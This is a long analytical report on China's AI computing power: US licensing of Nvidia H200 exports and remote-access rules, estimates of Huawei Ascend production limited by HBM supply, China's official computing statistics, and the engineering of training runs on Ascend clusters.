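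- The sale must not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The testing requirement means the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.

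Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and Washington approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

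Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

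According to Reuters reporting in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval by November, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If between three and ten companies received that many, the total is 30,000 to 100,000, the range in the table. Ten is a reasonable upper limit because Reuters had previously reported that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers.

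Nvidia's revenue is consistent with that range. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended October 25. At $25,000 per chip, roughly what Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply for an H100, that would be 96,000 chips.

The revenue is harder to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would cost $15 billion at the same price. Few of them could have arrived before the quarter began, since Kessler's statement in July also covered Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other places or periods, or the Reuters figure may be too high. If that figure is right, Beijing could add more computing power by admitting these chips than China got from all its legal purchases up to 2025.

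Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says Hong Kong can't supply enough power for the H200s held there, so Chinese companies can't easily use them there. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing's import restrictions could also explain the decision, because Nvidia has little reason to send more chips while so many are waiting for approval. Nvidia has left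 sales of licensed chips to China out of its forecast for the next quarter.

### Data centres outside China

For most of 2026, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. ChinaTalk estimates how many they rent by adding up known projects and allowing for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. None of the four main American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies.

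Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud providers own and subtracts what American laboratories rent. The upper figure is therefore a limit on what Chinese companies could rent, and there is no evidence that they rent close to that much.

The delay in communicating with distant data centres should matter little for a training run inside one data centre, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that rented chips are useful for large runs. The chips have to exchange data with each other constantly, but engineers in China only need to send instructions and training data and collect the results. A bigger problem is that a million H100-equivalents are spread over many sites, few of which may be large enough for a frontier-class run. Chinese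 restrictions on sending user data abroad could also make training on rented chips harder.

In November 2026 Washington restricted these rentals. The CBS News headline *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* links the rule to scrutiny of Nvidia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, while American policymakers were examining Megaspeed.

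The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) It also says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The timing suggests that the scrutiny of Nvidia may have hastened the rule, but the announcement does not mention Nvidia.

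Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how the rule works. Since November 19, a seller anywhere in the world has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's rate in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in the format. For H100s, the threshold is

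12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips.

At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 15 months to train the earlier example model, which needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore exempts small customers but covers any company renting enough chips to train a large model in a reasonable time. Companies can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

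Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". This threat matters less to data centres that don't plan to buy more American chips, so some rented capacity could remain available for a while, but it will be harder to expand or replace. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the content that users see. This could matter to ByteDance because TikTok relies on such a system.

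The Bureau of Industry and Security had already confirmed in May 2026 that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips even outside China, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Data centres that had received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice. The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies based in the United States.

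### How long the chips stay useful

ChinaTalk counts the chips that China has acquired, including any that have since failed. If 5 percent fail each year, the 463,000 H100-equivalents bought legally would fall to about 400,000 by the end of 2026. Losses would be highest among the A100s, at about 23 percent after five years. Smuggled chips might fail faster because Nvidia doesn't service them. If 10 percent failed each year, 19 percent would be lost after two years. These failure rates are assumptions, but the losses would be small compared with the uncertainty about smuggling.

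Owners are also unlikely to retire these chips soon because of electricity costs. It makes sense to keep an old chip as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rest of the server and the cooling double each chip's power use, an H800 costs about $1,000 a year to run. The A100s needed to match it, about 3.2 of them, cost about $1,800 a year to run.

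Replacing old Nvidia chips costs much more in China than in the United States. With the purchase price spread over five years, each H100-equivalent costs about $3,500 a year from a B300 at $40,000 and about $14,600 a year from an Ascend 950DT at its September price, before electricity. Export controls therefore give Chinese companies a reason to keep old Nvidia chips longer than American companies would.

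For training, old chips lose value mainly because newer models need more computing power. Suppose a cluster could train a frontier-class model in 30 days and its owner is willing to wait 120. It has four times the computing power it needs. Each year, the required training compute grows by a factor g and a share f of the chips fails. The cluster remains large enough for

years = ln(4) ÷ ln(g ÷ (1 − f)).

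| Growth in required compute | 5% of chips fail each year | 10% of chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 years | 13 years |
| Doubles each year | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Triples each year | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |

When requirements grow quickly, the failure rate hardly matters. A company could extend these times by combining clusters, and older chips remain useful for smaller models and inference.

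New training methods can also reduce an old chip's value. The A100, like the 910C, does not support FP8 arithmetic, so for a lab that trains in FP8 it is worth 0.16 of an H100 instead of 0.32.

### The dispute over sales

Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of revenue and of the feedback it needs to improve its chips and software. They believe strict controls backfire by speeding up China's own chip production. The Trump administration has also argued that the chips it allows are generations behind the best, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

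Opponents of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China argue that the sales give it computing power it can't yet produce itself. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

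The argument about revenue is weak while Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that a persistent shortage of Huawei's chips had let Cambricon win customers, and a year later Huawei was raising prices sharply. When chips are this scarce, an H200 sale doesn't necessarily replace an Ascend sale. Large imports could still push down prices. A 20 percent price cut on the 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install would cost Huawei about $1.2 billion, but it probably wouldn't reduce the number of chips Huawei could make in the short term, since memory is its main constraint.

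The argument that access to Nvidia chips deprives Huawei of feedback is stronger. Engineers who work with CUDA, Nvidia's software, are not finding and fixing problems in CANN, Huawei's equivalent. As of 2025, major customers such as Alibaba and Tencent mostly used Huawei's chips to run models they had already trained. Access to Nvidia hardware for training, in China or abroad, probably slowed Huawei's progress on training software. However, Huawei would still get some feedback if customers used both kinds of chips. A shortage of Ascend chips also limits how many engineers can work with them.

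Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200, as though it expected them to hold back Chinese chips. This supports part of the case for sales. But it also means that Washington can't keep China dependent simply by approving sales, because Beijing can admit enough chips to cover the worst shortages and reserve the rest of the market for domestic companies.

Controls seem to encourage domestic production. Without competition from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers can charge higher prices and attract customers that would otherwise prefer CUDA. That gives them more money to invest and makes it less risky to build new factories. But Huawei's shipment growth in 2025 is poor evidence of this effect, because it depended mostly on dies from TSMC and stockpiled foreign memory.

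Events in 2025 also give little reason to think that looser controls would slow China's efforts. After the United States restricted the H20 in April, some buyers turned to smuggled Nvidia chips. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of them in about three months. When the United States reversed the restriction in July, China kept out the H20s and continued to promote its own chips. Blocking Nvidia sales may encourage Chinese chipmakers, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much they can produce even when demand is high. Export controls as a whole could therefore still reduce Chinese output for several years.

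The claim that sales add computing power has the best support. At FP8 precision, 600,000 H200s would provide as much computing power as about 1.2 million Ascend 950s, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates will be produced in all of 2026. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories could use chips from the H200's generation to build supercomputers that perform similarly to the best American ones, for about 50 percent more money. It also estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China if there were no exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 exports were unrestricted. Current policy is much stricter than unrestricted export. Washington approved about a quarter of the chips that companies applied to sell, and Beijing admitted only a small part of those.

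*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from another think tank, FDD, argues that even small quantities are a serious risk. Deliveries to individual companies give this argument some support, since several have each received about 10,000 H200s, enough to train the example model in 35 days at 40 percent utilisation. The additional risk depends on what other chips those companies can use. A company that already rents a larger cluster in Malaysia gains less from 10,000 H200s than one that doesn't. If the November rule reduces rentals, the H200s will become more valuable to both.

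IFP expected Huawei to have no chip as powerful as the H200 until the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Huawei now plans to release the 960DT, which would match the H200's FP8 rate, in the first quarter of that year. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, H200 sales would still add computing power in 2027, but mainly because Huawei can't make enough 960DTs.

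## Adding up China's AI chip output

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will build 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Multiplying the number of each model by its performance gives the year's output in H100-equivalents:

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
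| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or an average of 3.9 per chip. Nvidia would therefore ship about four times as many chips as Huawei, each nearly seven times as powerful on paper, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure would reach 6 percent.

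If Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's AI chip output, the national total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The United States also has suppliers besides Nvidia. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU accelerators, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Checking the 2026 estimate

The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. Its shipments rose by a similar percentage from the first half of 2025 to the second, if that year's total was about 800,000.

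Repeating that growth depends partly on the 950DT, which was not yet on sale in the first half. Huxiu's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu expects to supply 950DT systems at scale only around the end of 2026 or early 2027. This timetable is consistent with CXMT's slow start on HBM. The 950PR may also be weaker than the table assumes, since Huawei's Atlas 350 card runs it 22 percent below the planned rate.

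If Huawei finishes only 50,000 950DTs in 2026 and every 950PR runs at the Atlas 350's speed, its output would be about 660,000 H100-equivalents from 1.23 million chips, or 2.9 percent of Nvidia's. The news from the second half of 2026 fits this lower estimate better than the estimate of 880,000.

Revenue is a weaker check. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). For 1.5 million chips, that averages $8,000 each, which looks low for a mix that includes 950DTs at $20,000 or more. Huawei may be selling fewer chips. But it based the forecast on early orders for the 950PR, before prices rose, and it doesn't sell every chip it makes. At its Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, Huawei owns Ascends equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according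 to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

### Why market shares differ

IDC counted about 2 million accelerators in the Chinese market in the first half of 2026. Huawei accounted for 28 percent of the total and about 43 percent of non-Nvidia accelerators. Its share of Chinese designers' output is about 80 percent when measured by computing power, because its Chinese rivals sell weaker chips. ChinaTalk's figures imply that the average chip from Alibaba's T-Head unit provides 0.15 H100-equivalents and the average Cambricon chip provides 0.26.

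Nvidia's share is harder to interpret because IDC did not say which models made up the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators it counted (34 percent of the market). They would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were H20s, or 1.5 million if all were B300s, which is more than Huawei will make all year. The US government had let very few H200s through by July, so the count probably includes older stock, weaker models or smuggled chips.

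Forecasts of market share use still other definitions. Bernstein, an investment research firm, thinks Nvidia's share of China's AI GPU market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the high-end market in 2026. Converting either forecast into H100-equivalents would require knowing which chips it covers.

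### Output, domestic output and installed stock

Writers on China's chips often mix up three totals, which differ by a factor of more than 20:

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output, with memory from all sources | 880,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 output using only Chinese-made HBM | 121,000 |
| All chips available to Chinese companies in early 2026 | 2.8 million |

The second total covers only the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects to use HBM from CXMT and XMC. It leaves out the 950PR, even though a Chinese company probably makes that chip's slower memory. Including the 950PR brings the total for chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates that Huawei produces "less than 4%" and "around 1%" as much computing power as Nvidia are compatible because the first covers everything Huawei makes in 2026, while the second is a forecast through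 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

The third total is an accumulated stock, which ChinaTalk estimates at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts 904,000 of these as Chinese-made, including about 700,000 from Huawei. The rest of the stock consists of the imported, smuggled and rented chips described in the previous section.

ChinaTalk concludes that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's AI computing power, while Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. Most of the difference comes from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without them, ChinaTalk's total for China falls to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the 20 million it uses as the world total.

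### Why the gap is 200-fold on Chinese HBM

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly 200 times smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI divides this gap into two factors:

computing power = usable HBM × computing power per gigabyte.

The first factor roughly follows from the chips' specifications. Nvidia's B300 and Rubin each have 288 gigabytes of memory, so 5.9 million of them need about 1.7 billion gigabytes. Huawei's 240,000 950DTs, at 96 gigabytes each, need 23 million. The ratio is about 74, close to Epoch AI's figure of 73.

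For the second factor, Nvidia gets 23 million H100-equivalents from its 1.7 billion gigabytes, or 0.0135 per gigabyte. A 96-gigabyte 950DT provides 0.0053. The ratio is about 2.6, and Epoch AI's more detailed model gives 2.7. The full gap is then

73 × 2.7 ≈ 197.

By 2028, Epoch AI expects the factors to be 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100. The memory factor shrinks because CXMT expands from a very low base and its yields improve. The factor for computing power per gigabyte of memory grows because that ratio falls in Huawei's chips and rises in Nvidia's. Huawei's 960DT has twice the computing power of the 96-gigabyte 950DT but three times the memory, so it provides 0.0035 H100-equivalents per gigabyte. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have slightly more computing power than Rubin and less memory, 256 gigabytes, giving it about 0.0375 H100-equivalents per gigabyte.

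The result depends heavily on how much memory the Rubin Ultra will have, which is uncertain. According to early reports, each chip would have 1 terabyte. Nvidia could then build only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply, and the gap in 2028 would be roughly 25-fold instead of 100-fold. More recent reports describe versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, which would make the gap wider than Epoch AI's median.

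Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth. On that measure the gap is 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028, when Huawei's chips would have the bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's forecasts through 2028 count only chips with Chinese HBM. The 2027 figure below instead comes from applying CXMT's current yields to the 118 million gigabytes calculated in the memory section.

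| Year | Huawei, Chinese HBM only (million H100-equivalents) | Nvidia (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.12 | 23 |
| 2027 | 0.33 | tens of millions |
| 2028 | just under 1 | nearly 100 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 | no estimate |

Launching the 960DT early doesn't change the 2027 figure, because the chip has twice the computing power of a 144-gigabyte 950DT but also needs twice the memory.

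Chips with slower memory could change the total much more. If Huawei made 750,000 950PRs again in 2027, those chips would add 380,000 H100-equivalents and more than double the total. In 2028, the same number of 960PRs would add 760,000. Huawei's output in 2028 is therefore more likely to be around 2 percent of Nvidia's than 1 percent, although nearly half of it would be poorly suited to decode and reinforcement learning.

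Even very high production forecasts leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It finds that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's chip production doubles, because Nvidia's output of computing power grows faster.

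Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes the 600,000 HBM wafers a month mentioned earlier. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 16 petaflops in FP4 and 384 gigabytes of memory. Output would then be 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a rough scenario. Huawei has since announced an FP8 target for the 980 that is about 10 percent lower than those assumptions imply.

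Memory might not be the limit in that scenario. A wafer of 950 dies provides about 25 chips, or 12.6 H100-equivalents, at the yields used earlier. On a process 20 percent denser, it would provide about 15. Making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year would then take

12,000,000 ÷ 15 ÷ 12 ≈ 67,000 to 18,000,000 ÷ 15 ÷ 12 = 100,000 wafers a month,

before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, and phones and other companies' chips need some of those. Better circuit designs or yields would reduce the number, but without them the optimistic case needs a large expansion at SMIC as well as at CXMT.

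### Which assumptions matter most

CXMT has little effect on the 2026 total because most of that year's chips use foreign HBM or none. If CXMT and XMC supplied no HBM, Huawei's output would fall from 880,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents. Removing smuggled memory would lower it to 720,000, partly because smuggling in 2025 left Huawei more of its stockpile for 910Cs. Raising or lowering Huawei's share of that stockpile by ten percentage points changes the total by about 100,000.

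By 2028 the stockpile is gone, and the supply of Chinese HBM matters much more. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The baseline is 590,000 H100-equivalents, assuming CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis forecasts, its yield stays at 25 percent, Huawei gets 65 percent of CXMT's HBM, and Huawei puts all its HBM into 960DTs.

| Change | 2028 output (H100-equivalents) | Difference |
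|---|---|---|
| HBM yield of 50% | 1,180,000 | +100% |
| CXMT's expansion six months late | 435,000 | −26% |
| CXMT's expansion a year late | 310,000 | −47% |
| Huawei gets 50% of CXMT's HBM | 470,000 | −20% |
| Huawei gets 80% of CXMT's HBM | 710,000 | +20% |
| Smuggling at Epoch AI's estimated 2026 rate | 615,000 | +5% |
| Smuggling at ten times that rate | 860,000 | +46% |

The result depends most on CXMT's HBM yield, followed by delays to the company's expansion. Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 is higher than 590,000 mainly because Epoch AI expects yields to improve. Doubling the yield is plausible, since SK Hynix's is higher still, but CXMT has not yet shown that it can make HBM in volume at any yield.

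Smuggling would have to grow enormously to matter as much. In another Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese manufacturers supply to it in 2028, and its output reaches 11 million H100-equivalents, about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the price a Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026, it would cost about $450 billion.

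The time from wafer to finished chip matters too, because CXMT's capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI allows five months, which could be too short. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's part of the process takes eight months, from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. If memory also took eight months, the starting figure for 2028 would fall by about 14 percent.

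### Higher estimates of output

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year, worth about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, if memory were not a limit. The higher figure is an estimate of capacity to make logic dies, not a forecast of finished chips.

They also wrote in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei avoided that limit by building the 950PR with slower memory, which they had considered unsuitable for leading models. They may have overestimated CXMT's HBM output, but they underestimated how many chips Huawei would make without HBM.

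Chinese reports of shortages are difficult to turn into production figures. Huxiu's article puts the supply of chips from SMIC's N+2 process at about 2.6 million and says Huawei has reserved 43 percent of the capacity, which would be 1.1 million chips. It doesn't specify whether these are dies or finished accelerators, which matters because a 910C needs two dies. It also gives a shortfall of about 40 percent while putting demand at more than ten times supply, so the two figures can't refer to the same market. Huawei's statements are consistent with a shortage. Xu said the company supplies as many chips as it can produce, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes a "candid admission" that supply can't keep up.

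### China's official computing statistics

China's government publishes totals for "intelligent computing", meaning computing power for AI. The country had 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to an industry ministry official quoted in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites this total alongside examples of Chinese chips' progress. But the total measures installed capacity, including Nvidia chips, so it can't show how many chips China makes.

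The official did not specify a number format. If the total refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches 989 teraflops, it is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. In FP8 it would be equivalent to half as many. The table converts the official figures on the 16-bit assumption:

| Date | Exaflops | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 76 | 77,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 797,000 |
| September 2025 (implied by the growth rate) | 1,054 | 1.07 million |
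| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The June 2024 figure comes from 刘's *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (2024), and the June 2025 figure from the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's estimate found the December figure in a speech on the National Data Administration's website.

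The 2024 figure can't be a complete count in 16-bit arithmetic, because the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had bought legally by October 2023 alone come to about 214 exaflops. The government probably changed the number format, which machines it counted, or both before June 2025, so the tenfold increase between the first two rows is not a real growth rate.

In *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), 中国信息通信研究院, a research institute under the industry ministry, gives two totals for all types of computing in 2023. It counts 230 exaflops from data-centre infrastructure and 435 from the equipment that manufacturers shipped over about six years. The AI portion of the second total, about two-thirds or 290 exaflops, is nearly four times the official figure for June 2024.

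The figure for the end of 2025 is easier to reconcile with outside estimates. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, compared with 1.6 million in the table. If the official total were measured in FP8, it would equal only 800,000 H100-equivalents, less than ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips alone, so it was more likely measured in 16-bit.

Short-term growth in the official series is less reliable. On the 16-bit reading, China added about 540,000 H100-equivalents in the last three months of 2025, nearly as much as Huawei made in the whole year. Some of that increase probably came from counting more machines, or from differences between the two agencies' methods. China added about a million more in the next nine months. At the rates estimated above, Chinese designers would have produced 600,000 to 800,000 of those in that time. The other 200,000 to 400,000 would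 be imports, smuggled chips and older machines that the government had not counted before.

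## Making a training run work on Ascend chips

A developer with thousands of accelerators has to divide a model among them, write software that keeps each chip's arithmetic units busy, and recover when some chips fail. This work can matter as much as the number of chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how engineers raised utilisation on Ascend 910Cs from 11.67 to 34.22 percent without changing the hardware. Training the example model from the first section, which needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would take 186 days on 8,192 of these chips at the lower rate and 64 days at the higher one.

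### Matrix units, vector units and CANN

Each of the 910C's two dies has 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The matrix cores multiply blocks of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. The vector cores handle the rest, such as adding lists of numbers, rescaling them and converting them between formats. Software has to move data between the chip's main memory, several small buffers and the cores, and a core sits idle if its data arrives late.

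CANN connects this hardware to the frameworks in which developers write models, such as PyTorch. Its driver controls the chip, and its runtime allocates memory and starts each piece of work. Its libraries contain kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip. One library, HCCL, moves data between chips, as NCCL does for Nvidia chips. CANN also has a graph engine that merges operations and plans memory use across a whole model. Huawei offers its own framework, MindSpore, and an adapter for PyTorch.

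With the adapter, a model built from standard PyTorch operations may need few changes to run on an Ascend. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, call the process "almost friction-free". But leading developers also write their own CUDA kernels, which are designed for Nvidia's way of running many small threads and moving their data. In an Ascend kernel, one part runs on the server's CPU and divides the work into tiles that fit the chip's buffers, while another runs on the chip and schedules each transfer and calculation. Engineers can therefore keep the mathematics of a CUDA kernel but have to rewrite most of the code.

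In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) had much more trouble than Huawei's description suggests. Yu ran two models based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend devices. The models worked only after twelve patches to the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Many features worked separately but failed together, such as image input and splitting a model across two groups of chips. The software also lacked a compiler that Nvidia users rely on to generate efficient kernels as a program runs, so operations outside Huawei's library ran one at a time. Yu was running finished models, but training depends on the same driver and many of the same libraries, and it also needs a backward version of most operations to calculate corrections to the weights.

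The Shenzhen engineers profiled one training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and found 206,503 separate kernel launches. The matrix cores were busy more than 90 percent of the time while multiplying the weights of the model's expert layers. The slowest kernel, part of the backward calculation for DeepSeek's attention method, took 17 percent of all computing time but did vector arithmetic for less than a tenth of that time. It spent most of the rest moving data and calculating memory addresses. Another 6 percent of computing time went to 40,000 conversions between number formats.

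Merging small operations into one kernel removes much of this waste, because intermediate results can stay in the chip's buffers. In one case the engineers replaced six kernels with one and cut the time per step from 1.48 seconds to 0.17. They also built an AI agent that rewrites kernels, tests them on real Ascend chips and keeps a new version only if it gives correct results and is at least 2 percent faster. The agent made the slow attention kernel up to 24 percent faster. Nvidia's software lead comes partly from years of tuning kernels by hand, so coding agents could help Huawei's users catch up in less time than Nvidia took.

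### Racks, CloudMatrix and SuperPoDs

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Training with AdamW, a common method for updating weights, takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their corrections and several running averages. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters therefore needs about 26 terabytes, equal to the memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs, before counting any intermediate results. Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

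- In data parallelism, groups of chips process different text and add up their corrections after each step.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass results along the line.
- In expert parallelism, chips hold different "experts". These are sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of them.

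All of these methods need fast links. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the systems that Nvidia and Huawei build to connect chips at high speed:

| System | Chips | Speed per chip (TB/s) | Can all chips communicate at full speed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | No |

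Nvidia keeps the heaviest communication inside a rack. Between racks, the speed falls ninefold, to 0.1 terabytes per second per chip. CloudMatrix has slower links but keeps their full speed between racks with optical cables. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between chips in different CloudMatrix servers is less than 3 percent lower than between chips in the same server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond.

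CloudMatrix's links are also fast enough for the chips they connect. A 910C has about 0.51 terabytes per second of link speed for each petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic. A B300 has about 0.40, assuming its 16-bit rate is half its FP8 rate. But a developer needs nearly three 910Cs to match one B300, and dividing a model among more chips usually creates more traffic.

Huawei can't connect 8,192 chips in the same way. In the SuperPoD, which it planned to ship in late 2026, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. The 1 terabyte per second in the table is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Data going to a distant chip shares links with other chips' traffic, so it may arrive much more slowly.

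Suppose each chip computes for 30 milliseconds and has to send 10 gigabytes during that time. At full speed the transfer takes 10 milliseconds and causes no delay. If four chips use the same link at once and each gets a quarter of its speed, the transfer takes 40 milliseconds. Each chip then waits 10 milliseconds for data, so it is idle a quarter of the time. Huawei hasn't published the speed between distant parts of the SuperPoD, so outsiders can't calculate the actual idle time.

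Mixture-of-experts models suit this layout best. Spreading the experts over many chips means each chip stores and runs fewer of them, which helps when individual chips are weak. Epoch AI notes that the messages between experts are very small, so how quickly chips can send messages matters more than the capacity of each link. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, doesn't have this advantage. Its tensor parallelism would also slow down if the chips sharing a multiplication were far apart, because they have to exchange results before the next layer can start.

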